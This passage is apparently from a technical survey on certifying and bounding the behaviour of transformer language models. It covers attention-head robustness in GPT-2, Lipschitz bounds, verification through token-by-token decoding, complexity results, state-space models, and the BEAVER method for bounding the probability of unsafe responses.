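Wang and colleagues identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads, which detect that a word has appeared before. Zhang, Huang and colleagues revisited this finding. Both heads are in the first attention layer, so there were no earlier layers to linearise. They used 60 sentences, each with a repeated name, and examined attention at the name's second occurrence.

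On unchanged inputs, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern in all 60 sentences and head 0.1 in 36. At radius 0.0005, the method certified that head 0.10 keeps its most-attended token in all 60 sentences, but certified this for head 0.1 in only one. At radius 0.001, it certified 95% of sentences for head 0.10 and none for head 0.1. At radius 0.002, it certified none for either head.

A failed certificate doesn't prove that head 0.1 changes its target. But attacks showed that first-layer bounds on GPT-2 were nearly tight at radius 0.001, so the difference between the heads is probably real. Two heads that perform the same task on ordinary inputs can differ greatly in stability.

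### What a sampled remainder guarantees

The results for deeper layers are sound only if the remainder r_t covers the largest change in the derivative anywhere in the input set, which is too hard to compute tightly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead compute the derivative at 30 sampled points, take the largest change they find, add a small allowance and multiply by a safety factor. The largest change among 30 samples can be well below the true maximum, and no fixed factor is guaranteed to make up the difference. The resulting set can therefore leave out values that the network can reach, so the certificates for deeper layers are estimates rather than proofs.

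The problem has shown up in practice. With a safety factor of 1.5, attacks overturned two certified GPT-2 predictions. After the factor was raised to 2 for GPT-2, attacks overturned no certified predictions in 450 tests on the two models. This is useful evidence, but the new factor was chosen to remove the known failures, and a stronger attack might find more.

The paper's attacks still contradict some of its other results. In the last layer of a four-layer synthetic model, the method certified 34 of 40 attention patterns at radius 0.005, but only 32 survived attack, so at least two certificates were wrong. The conflict is larger for a different first-layer test, which uses no sampled remainder and checks whether the most-attended token always receives at least 20% of the attention. For GPT-2 small at radius 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, but only 44.8% survived attack. The test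 used for the duplicate-token heads shows no such conflict on GPT-2.

The printed formula for the connector is also unsound because it multiplies the whole vector r_t by one variable, which forces the errors in all coordinates to scale together. If r_t = (0.1, 0.1) and the actual error is (0.1, −0.1), the set doesn't contain that error. It also implies that the difference between the two coordinates has no error, when the actual error is 0.2. A sound version would need a separate variable for each coordinate, which would add many generators and remove some of the cancellation.

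The paper also gives a remainder formula that needs no sampling, but it is too loose to use. For the last layer of the four-layer model at radius 0.005, it gives about 125, compared with 0.06 from sampling. LayerNorm already limits each coordinate there to 2.6 times its trained scale, so a remainder of 125 adds no information.

Sound methods can sometimes handle a small pretrained model after minor changes to the model. On BERT-tiny at radius 0.002, α-CROWN certified 8 of 10 sentences in about 12 seconds each. Running it required replacing GELU with a similar function, so the proofs apply to a slightly different model.

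### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The formula that avoids sampling relies on a Lipschitz bound, a number K that limits how quickly a function can change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A function has a Lipschitz bound K if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Kd. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. If K bounds a model's logits in l2 distance and the top logit exceeds the runner-up by m, the model's answer stays the same for all inputs within a radius of m/(√2K). Once K is known, certifying an input takes only one ordinary run of the model. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives a bound for the whole model, so K can grow exponentially with depth.

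Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that ordinary attention has no finite K that works for all inputs. The argument works even if each token is a single number. Let the score between tokens i and j be xᵢxⱼ, and let each token be its own value. If xᵢ = 0, all its scores are 0, so each of the N tokens gets weight 1/N. The derivative of the output at position i with respect to xᵢ is then the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, which can be arbitrarily large because the other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

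For the tokens 0, R and −R, this derivative is 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. A small change to the first token shifts weight between the other two. A larger R makes this shift faster and puts those two tokens farther apart, so the derivative grows with R². R can be as large as we like, so the derivative has no upper limit.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, but known bounds on that constant grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. LayerNorm bounds the inputs, but it can amplify changes when the variance is small. With the usual constant c = 10⁻⁵ added to the variance, the amplification can reach about 316 times the trained scale.

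Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, so tokens far from the query get very little weight. In the example with 0, R and −R, using the scores −(xᵢ − xⱼ)², the weighted variance never exceeds 0.47, however large R is. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only if queries and keys use the same weight matrix. The proven bound on this constant in l2 distance grows roughly as √N log N for N tokens.

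This bound is still large for a deep model. With 128 tokens and 64 coordinates per head, the part that doesn't depend on the trained weights is about 17. If the weights contribute a factor of 1, an attention block with a skip connection has a bound of about 18, and twelve of these blocks have a combined bound of about 10¹⁵.

### Training with a Lipschitz bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tried to keep this product small throughout training. They removed LayerNorm and divided attention scores by d instead of √d. With a further scaling factor, this division gives attention a Lipschitz bound of 1 when its input vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They also limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step.

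Residual connections needed a change too. Even if a block f has a bound of 1, x + f(x) can double a change to its input, so 24 such additions can multiply it by nearly 17 million. For a network with N layers, Newhouse and colleagues instead used the weighted average

((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)f(x),

which has a bound of 1 whenever f does.

On Shakespeare text, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Internet text was much harder. The table gives next-token accuracy for models with about 145 million parameters.

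| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

With a bound of 10, accuracy fell by almost half. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless for certification. The model's real sensitivity is probably much lower, since its activations stayed small, but the product of layer bounds doesn't capture this.

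Even a bound of 10 certifies little for a large vocabulary. It limits the root-mean-square change across all the logits, but the whole change could fall on two of them. With 50,257 logits, a perturbation of size δ could reduce the margin between those two by about 3,170δ. A margin of 1 therefore gives a certified radius of only 0.0003. The embeddings have a root-mean-square size of up to 1, and replacing one word with another would usually require a change far larger than this radius.

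Training directly on a verifier's bounds can do much less harm to small classifiers, and in the ARC-Tran experiment it hardly reduced ordinary accuracy. But that model had one layer and no LayerNorm, and the method needs usable bounds at every training step, which aren't yet available for deep language models.

Lipschitz methods have gone further with images, where *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled certified classifiers to a billion parameters. For an existing language model, a more practical option is randomised smoothing, this time with random noise added to each copy of the input instead of deletions. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that this also enforces a Lipschitz bound, which depends only on the noise and not on the model's architecture. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most likely classes have smoothed probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified l2 radius is

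(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ.

As with deletions, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. More noise gives a larger radius at the same probabilities but makes the input harder to classify. *LipNeXt* reports that estimating the probabilities takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, with a false certification rate typically below 0.1%.

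## Following bounds through token-by-token generation

A language model that writes text runs once for every token, and each run reads the tokens that earlier runs produced. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, split such a system into three parts: a transformer that turns the current text into next-token probabilities, a decoding rule that picks a token, and a context manager that decides what the transformer reads next. While the text still fits in the context window, the manager only has to append the new token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write this loop as a recursion. If F(w) is the token that the system picks after the text w, then

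w⁽⁰⁾ = x and w⁽ⁱ⁾ = w⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ · F(w⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾),

where x is the prompt and the dot means "followed by". The reachable set after n steps contains w⁽ⁿ⁾ for every x in the input set, and a verifier has to enclose it.

In practice, the system caches the keys and values of every position, so at each step it computes only those of the new token. Suppose the embedding of one prompt token varies. The new token comes from a finite table, so its embedding is known exactly, and so are its key and value in the first layer. But its first attention result averages over earlier positions, including the uncertain one, so its keys and values are uncertain from the second layer on. The original uncertainty therefore stays in the cache for the whole generation, even if every chosen token is certain.

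Because positions attend only backward, new tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so a verifier can reuse the bounds it has already computed. The verifier loses less precision if it stores these bounds as linear functions of the prompt's perturbation, or as zonotopes parameterized by it, because plain intervals would let the perturbation take a different value at each position.

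### Choosing a token is a jump

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. Suppose the text so far is "Taken together, these drugs are", the logit of "safe" lies in [4.2, 4.6], and the logit of "unsafe" lies in [4.0, 4.3]. The intervals overlap by only 0.1, but if "unsafe" has the higher logit for even one input, the next forward pass takes in a different word, and the two continuations may have nothing in common.

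The operations inside the network are continuous, so narrower input intervals eventually give narrower output intervals, but picking the top token is discontinuous. If the margin between two tokens lies in [−0.1, 0.6], either can be picked, and the next embedding can be either of two points in the embedding table. Narrowing the margin to [−0.001, 0.006] leaves both points possible and just as far apart. The set of next embeddings shrinks only when the interval no longer contains zero.

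The jump is also large compared with the certified radii. In BERT-tiny, those radii were only 1 to 2% of the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, and the runner-up may not be a near neighbour.

### Certify the token or branch

For greedy decoding, a verifier can proceed as follows.

1. Bound the difference between the logit of the expected token and that of every other token, over the whole input set.
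2. If every lower bound is positive, append the expected token and return to step 1.
3. If not, keep every token that no other token provably beats, and continue with a separate copy of the text for each.
4. End a branch when it reaches the end-of-text token or a length limit.
5. Check the property on every finished text.

The finished texts include everything the model can write from the input set, so the property holds if all of them satisfy it.

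If the margin is positive at every step, every input in the set produces the same text. This follows by induction, because the first token is the same for all inputs, so the second run always reads that same token, and so on. Errors don't build up from step to step as they do from layer to layer, because each proof starts again from the original input set and treats the tokens already chosen as exact. The certified radius of the whole text is the smallest radius of any step. If four steps have radii of 0.004, 0.003, 0.0008 and 0.005, the text has a radius of 0.0008. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same minimum rule to a different threat, changes to the training data.

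Longer texts are harder to certify because every token must pass. On GPT-2 small, the linearisation method from the previous section certified the next token for 92% of prompts at radius 0.001. If each step passed independently with this probability, a 20-token text would pass 19% of the time and a 100-token text 0.02%. These figures are only a rough guide because real steps are not independent, but certification of the whole text can fail at a single step where two words fit about equally well.

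When the bounds allow more than one next token, the verifier can at least narrow the input set on each branch. Suppose the perturbation is a single number x in [−1, 1], and token A's logit minus token B's is 0.5 + x. B wins only if x is at most −0.5, so the verifier can follow B with x in [−1, −0.5] and A with x in [−0.5, 1]. In a real network the difference isn't linear, but a linear upper bound on B's logit minus A's is enough to narrow B's branch, because B can win only where this bound is at least zero.

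Branching already works in a setting that needs no bound propagation. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) studies systems that retrieve relevant passages for a language model, when an attacker may have corrupted some of them. The model reads each passage separately, and the system adds up the resulting next-token probabilities. A corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which limits the tokens that could win. The certification procedure follows every token that could win at each step and returns a lower bound on the scores of all reachable answers, measured against a reference answer.

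The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible tokens at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 texts, and the verifier has to bound the logits 1,048,575 times, once before each choice. If each computation takes one second, the total is about 12 days. With three possible tokens per step, there are about 3.5 billion texts. But if only four of the 20 steps are ambiguous, with two possible tokens each, there are 16 texts. The number of ambiguous steps therefore matters far more than the length of the text.

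Loose bounds also add false branches, which no input takes. Exploring a false branch takes as much computation as exploring a real one, and a bad text on a false branch makes the proof fail.

### Why merging the branches fails

A verifier could avoid this growth by enclosing the embeddings of all possible tokens in one convex set and continuing with a single run. ARC joins LSTM states in a similar way to keep the computation manageable. But when the choices are tokens, most points in the merged set are not token embeddings.

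Suppose two tokens have embeddings −1 and 1, and the next margin is e² − 0.5, where e is the embedding. The margin is 0.5 for both tokens, but every convex set that contains both embeddings also contains their midpoint 0, where the margin is −0.5. A proof that the margin is positive therefore fails even with the smallest convex set and exact bounds on the network.

The merged set is also large. In BERT-tiny, merging a token with a neighbour at the median distance gives a half-width of 0.053 in the widest coordinate, at least 26 times the radii that were already hard to certify in deeper models. The resulting logit intervals are wide, so more tokens appear possible at the next step, and the next merged set has to contain all of them. After a few steps, the merged set may cover most of the vocabulary, and the bounds then hardly depend on the text the model has written.

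Xie and Alanwar tested a related construction on small state-space models they had trained to be certifiable. They put one box around the embeddings of a set of tokens and used it at every position of the context, so one proof covered every context written with those tokens. With a single repeated token, the proof succeeded for 85.5% of film reviews on one type of model and 75.7% on another, but with 8 or 64 tokens it succeeded for none. Intervals suit these models much better than they suit attention, so merging tokens this way is unlikely to work better in a transformer.

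### Sampling makes every text reachable

Many systems sample the next token instead of always taking the most probable one. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. A model that samples from the whole vocabulary can therefore write any text after any prompt. For 20 tokens of GPT-2 output, the reachable set contains 50,257²⁰ texts, or about 10⁹⁴, including every harmful one of that length. Tighter relaxations cannot help here, because even the exact reachable set does not exclude any text.

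Kolaitis and Sengupta note that systems often restrict the candidate tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. This shrinks the set of reachable texts, but with k = 40 there are still about 10³² texts of 20 tokens.

The cut-off in top-k and top-p sampling is another jump, because a small change in the logits can move a token in or out of the permitted group. For top-k, a verifier can exclude a token only if at least k others provably have higher logits. For top-p, it can exclude a token if the tokens with provably higher logits always have a total probability of at least p.

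Fixing the random seed makes the choice deterministic again, and Cui and colleagues treat sampling with a fixed seed as an ordinary decoding rule. The system divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a given random number. If the number is 0.63 and the segment for "the" always contains [0.55, 0.70], the system is certain to pick "the". But such a proof covers only one sequence of random numbers, and users will get different sequences.

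For ordinary sampling, it is useful to know the probability of a bad text. The possible texts form the generation tree, with a probability on every branch, and a text's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. In *BEAVER*, Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) bound the total probability of texts that satisfy a property. They point out that earlier network verifiers cannot handle random choice, repeated runs and decoding rules together.

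### What complexity theory says about exact answers

Branching can take exponential time, and complexity theory largely rules out an exact method that avoids exponential time in the worst case. The results depend on whether the model generates intermediate text and how precisely it calculates.

For models that read a text once, the basic problem is again whether they accept any text at all. Sälzer and colleagues' undecidability result for idealised attention holds even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with input length. In a related result for ordinary softmax, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that softmax transformers can test any polynomial condition on how often each token occurs. For example, a transformer could accept exactly the texts with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b" for which x² − 2y² = 1, such as "aaabb", since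 9 − 8 = 1.

Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations. Whether a softmax transformer accepts any input is therefore undecidable too, even with two attention layers and no information about token positions. The proof for transformers relies on allowing inputs of any length and precision that grows with input length.

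Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study how hard the problem is with fixed precision, where it is decidable. In their transformers, each position attends to a single highest-scoring position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the running time is doubly exponential in the worst case.

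These transformers can check very long counters. An input might contain 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, with a marker after each number. At each marker, attention finds the previous marker, and the network checks that the number has increased by one. A more elaborate version gives transformers whose size grows only polynomially in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion tokens, so testing shorter texts would find no accepted input even though one exists.

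If a transformer generates intermediate text, it can be undecidable whether it will ever produce a certain token, even for a single prompt. One run would answer this for a model that doesn't generate intermediate text, but a model that does can keep writing. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes how each output token becomes part of the next input, which makes transformers Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a program can. Earlier proofs used idealised attention, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax, using relative position encodings for general inputs.

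In the proof, a transformer simulates a counter machine, a simple computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. The transformer writes a token for each step. A counter's value follows from how many tokens of each kind the text contains, and attention can compare these counts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary counter machine eventually stops, so none can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind eventually writes its final token.

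Real models have a fixed window and fixed precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single finite-precision transformer is not Turing-complete, even with generated intermediate steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gets Turing completeness by letting the window grow with the memory the computation needs. With a fixed window, greedy decoding eventually either stops or repeats earlier window contents, after which it loops. This makes the question decidable for any single prompt that fits in the window. But GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible contents, so waiting for a repetition is impractical.

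The context manager also affects what the system can compute. Cui and colleagues show that if the manager replaces old text with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of working memory. If the manager slides the window along the text, dropping a token from the front for each one added at the end, the memory grows in proportion to the input. If the manager can run programs as a tool, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer does. A proof about an agent that uses tools therefore has to cover the tools too.

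With a limit on the number of generated tokens, the branching procedure always finishes in principle.

### Recurrences that intervals can follow

State-space models and older recurrent networks keep a state of fixed size, which they update after every token. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that the same acceptance problem is undecidable in general for state-space models, even though the state has a fixed size. But with a constant number of bits per value, the state can take only finitely many values. If a text leads to the same state twice, the part in between can be cut out without changing the result. The shortest accepted text is therefore at most exponentially long, whereas the bound for the hard-attention transformers above is doubly exponential. For state-space models that update each coordinate separately, the problem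 is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it.

A fixed-size state also helps bound propagation, but not for every kind of update. Xie and Alanwar write the update as

hₜ = Tₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where hₜ is the state after token t, the matrix Tₜ determines how much of the old state survives, and uₜ is the new contribution. Interval bounds can lose precision when the verifier computes the ranges of Tₜ and uₜ from the token. They can lose more when it applies the update again and again.

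| Update | Examples | Repeated interval updates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies each coordinate by its own non-negative number | Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real coefficients | Add no loss |
| Rotates pairs of coordinates while shrinking them | S4D with complex coefficients | Can diverge |
| Uses gates that read the old state | LSTM, GRU | Can stay wide although the true range is tiny |

The update is exact when each coordinate has its own non-negative factor, because each coordinate's interval maps to another interval. If h lies in [−r, r], the factor is 0.5 and u lies in [−1, 1], the new half-width is 0.5r + 1. Starting from zero, the half-width grows to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2, and the state can reach both ends of every interval.

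This doesn't make the whole bound tight. In ordinary trained models of this kind, as a small perturbation grew, the interval bound on the margin fell 508 to 178,000 times as fast as the margin itself could. But this looseness hardly changed with length, as its median changed by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06 between contexts of 256 and 4,096 tokens.

For rotations, the wrapping effect described for residual blocks can build up from token to token. Xie and Alanwar's example uses the same 45° rotation with shrinkage to 85%. If each token adds at most 0.5ε to each coordinate, the state's length never exceeds about 4.7ε. But the interval half-width is multiplied by 1.2 at every step, reaching 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t tokens and about 200 million times ε after 100.

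Disks fix the problem, because a rotated disk is still a disk. For fixed rotations with one real input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the true radius, however long the context is. On two trained models, interval bounds overflowed 64-bit arithmetic for almost every document after 1,024 tokens of context, while disks certified 89% and 93.5% of documents in the limit of an infinite context, at a perturbation of only 10⁻⁸.

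Gated networks are harder to bound. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM whose true output range is proportional to the size of the perturbation, but whose interval bound settles at a width of at least 0.94 for any nonzero perturbation. In trained LSTMs and GRUs, interval bounds certified no document when the changed token was 128 or more positions before the end. Zonotopes could certify documents with the changed token farther from the end, and this distance grew with the number of generators.

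### One certificate for every context length

When bounding repeated updates loses no precision, a verifier can find an interval that the state never leaves. Suppose each token updates a coordinate by h ← 0.9h + u, with u in [0.9, 1.1]. The interval [9, 11] maps to itself, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.9 = 9 and 0.9 × 11 + 1.1 = 11. A state that starts at zero moves toward this interval and stays within [0, 11]. The verifier can therefore use [0, 11] to bound the state before the document for a context of any length, including an empty one.

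Xie and Alanwar extend this idea to whole passages and several layers. Their certificate covers any number of copies of a passage before a document, even if an attacker perturbs each copy differently, and the computation doesn't depend on the number of copies. The bounds are loose because one set has to cover every context from empty to infinite. On ordinary trained models, the certificate succeeded for at most 0.5% of documents. A tighter version for the infinite limit succeeded for 84 to 93.5% at a perturbation of 10⁻⁸, but it doesn't cover any finite context.

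Training on the certificate worked much better. Small minGRU-type models reached 83.7% accuracy on film reviews and had certificates for any number of copies on 72.2% of documents when words could be replaced with synonyms. After 4,096 neutral words, though, they retained no detectable evidence of the preceding document. With the same training, two of three Mamba models scored below 78% accuracy.

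Training only on finite texts can hide how wide the bounds become on longer ones. For example, under the update h ← 0.9999h + 0.0001v, with v in [−1, 1], the half-width of the bound on h is only 0.05 after 512 tokens but approaches 1 as the context grows. A model trained for narrow bounds on 512-token documents can achieve them by slowing such coordinates down, without becoming any more robust on long contexts. This can happen in Mamba and minGRU, where slowing a coordinate also reduces each token's contribution to it.

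This argument does not apply to attention, which has no state of fixed size. The cache of GPT-2 small grows by 18,432 numbers with every token and reaches about 19 million for a full window. An interval can map to itself only if the state has the same coordinates before and after the update. The running average in ARC-Tran, from Zhang and colleagues, has a fixed size, but only for one query. Each new token has its own query, so the computation must go through all the stored keys and values again.

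Transformers have a bound that holds at any length. Attention weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so if every value vector lies in a box, the attention result lies in it too, no matter how many tokens there are. Normalisation guarantees such a box in every layer. But like the normalisation caps, this bound is the same for every prompt, so it can't be used to prove which token follows a particular prompt.

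## Bounding the probability of a bad response

Sampling from the whole vocabulary makes every text reachable, so a useful guarantee has to be about probabilities. For a single fixed prompt, these probabilities can be computed without relaxation, because one ordinary run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. The generation tree contains too many texts to check them all, but a verifier can check the most probable ones and compute the total probability of the rest.

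### BEAVER's two bounds

Suresh and colleagues built their verifier, BEAVER, on this fact. It needs a judge, which is any deterministic program that accepts or rejects a finished response. The goal is to bound P, the total probability of the responses that the judge accepts.

BEAVER stores the texts it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each node adds one token to its parent's text. Each node also records μ, the probability that the model's output begins with that text. The leaves of the trie form the frontier. At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved leaf with the highest μ. If the text is finished, BEAVER passes it to the judge. If not, it runs the model once and adds a child for every possible next token. The bounds are

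P_LB = total μ of the accepted leaves,
P_UB = P_LB + total μ of the unresolved leaves.

Suppose a first expansion puts 0.7 of the probability on safe finished responses, 0.1 on unsafe ones and 0.2 on an unfinished text. The probability of a safe response then lies in [0.7, 0.9]. Expanding the unfinished text splits its 0.2 into 0.15 safe, 0.03 unsafe and 0.02 still unfinished. The lower bound rises to 0.85, and the upper bound falls to 0.85 + 0.02 = 0.87.

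The bounds are sound because the frontier accounts for every response. An expanded text has a child for every token, so each possible response is either a leaf or a continuation of exactly one unfinished leaf. A leaf's continuations together have the same probability as the leaf, provided that generation always ends, which a length limit ensures. The lower bound treats every unresolved leaf as entirely good, and the upper bound treats it as entirely bad. Both bounds therefore hold after every step, so a user can stop at any time.

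Some judges can reject a text before it ends. For example, if any command that deletes files is unacceptable, a text containing one stays unacceptable whatever follows, so BEAVER can drop all its continuations at once. This shortcut is sound only if a violation persists in every continuation. Suresh and colleagues' toxicity judge meets this condition by definition, because it rejects a response if any beginning of it is toxic, but they assume that their rules about insecure code meet it.

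To save time and memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each expansion and adds the probability of the others to the upper bound. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also keeps only the most probable tokens, but it verifies only the restricted process, so its results do not cover the dropped tokens. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, 2026) starts from a similar restriction, then expands the pruned branches with the highest impact.

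### When the search stops

BEAVER stops when every unresolved text has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so by then BEAVER has expanded exactly the unfinished texts with probability above ε. Any other verifier that expands one text per run must also expand these to reach the same tolerance, so none can do it in fewer runs. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any one length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, the search therefore takes at most 32,000 runs.

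The tolerance applies to each open text separately. In a toy example from the paper, a model writes shell commands, and the judge rejects those that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs with bounds of [0.58, 0.91]. No open text has a probability above 0.08, but their probabilities add up to 0.33. If BEAVER rejects forbidden commands as soon as they appear, it needs only five runs and the upper bound drops to 0.83.

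The optimality result also concerns only the largest open text, so it doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval for a given number of runs or the most prompts settled. Suresh and colleagues tried another rule, which favours branches where violations have already been found. It took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many runs as BEAVER's rule but settled slightly more prompts.

### Results on models up to 70 billion parameters

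Suresh and colleagues verified five open-weight models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with a system prompt designed to break the model's safeguards.

- **Privacy:** the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- **Secure code:** a completion of C or C++ code must not match any of a set of rules for insecure patterns.
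- **Toxicity:** a classifier called Detoxify must score every beginning of the response below 0.5.

Responses had at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the other tasks. A prompt counts as risky if P_UB is below 0.9, as safe if P_LB is above 0.9, and as open otherwise. In the worked example, the prompt is open at [0.7, 0.9] and risky at [0.85, 0.87]. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

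| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

This method works on large models, whereas bound propagation struggles with the second layer of GPT-2. On privacy and toxicity, the 70-billion-parameter model needed slightly fewer runs than the 4-billion one, because the number of runs depends only on how the model distributes its probability. An average prompt took about 19 runs for privacy, 540 for toxicity and 1,140 for secure code. The two longer tasks took about two minutes per prompt.

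"Safe" is a weak label at this threshold, since it allows almost one bad response in ten. Repeating the same verification also changed 3 to 6 of 300 categories, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time.

The baseline was a simpler sound method that samples whole responses and adds the probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. It has to generate a full response every time, and repeated responses don't improve its bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline with less than a quarter of the runs. On secure code, it found 1.2 times as many with two thirds of the runs.

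An earlier version of the paper also tested correctness on 100 mathematical word problems, using a solver to check whether the model's formula matched the reference. The average probability of a correct answer lay in [0.343, 0.356] for Qwen3-4B, [0.395, 0.439] for Qwen2.5-14B, [0.404, 0.426] for Qwen3-30B-A3B and [0.435, 0.454] for Llama-3.3-70B. Suresh and colleagues rank the models by their lower bounds, but the intervals prove only part of that ranking, because the interval for Qwen2.5-14B contains the whole interval for Qwen3-30B-A3B and overlaps the one for Llama.

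### Why long answers stay open

BEAVER can sometimes reject a text early, but it can accept a text only once that text is finished. Suppose a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens and writes 32-token responses, all acceptable. Each ten-token text has probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER stops at ten tokens, after 1,023 runs. It has not yet seen a finished response, so the interval is still [0, 1].

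If the model instead gives the most probable token a probability of 0.99 at every step, the response made up of those tokens has a probability of 0.72 at 32 tokens and only 0.007 at 500.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this spread by the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. With a branching factor of 1.2, a typical 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so the verifier would have to finish a huge number of such responses to raise the lower bound noticeably. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment training concentrates probability sharply, especially early in a response, so aligned models should be easier to verify than their base models.

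A smaller tolerance helps slowly. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over 300 prompts per task.

| Task | ε | Average runs | Average gap | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| Secure code | 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| Secure code | 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 82 | 0.268 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561 | 0.224 | 103 |
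| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 95 |

If the toxicity trend continued, halving the remaining gap would take several hundred times as many runs. These responses have at most 32 tokens.

Refusals are hard to certify as safe because a model can phrase them in many ways, and each phrasing has too little probability to be worth expanding. Suresh and colleagues sampled written reasoning from models that reason before they answer, then used BEAVER to bound the probability of a bad answer after each sample. For one model, 301 samples on the toxicity task ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified one of the resulting answers as safe and nine as risky, and left the other 291 undecided.

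Less random sampling closes much of the gap. Lowering the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, favours the most probable tokens. With a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, only 9 secure-code prompts remained unresolved for Qwen3-4B, down from 144. A certificate applies only to the sampling settings it was computed for, so developers should verify the settings they deploy.

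### Bounds from sampling

Statistical sampling avoids the problem of length because it needs only whole responses and the judge's verdict on each. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to the probability p of a harmful response to one prompt. The method draws n independent responses and counts the harmful ones, x. The upper limit of the interval is the value of p at which x or fewer harmful responses would occur with probability α/2, and the lower limit is the value at which x or more would occur with that probability. The interval contains the true p with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the model or the length of its answers.

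If no response is harmful, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α/2, so it is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

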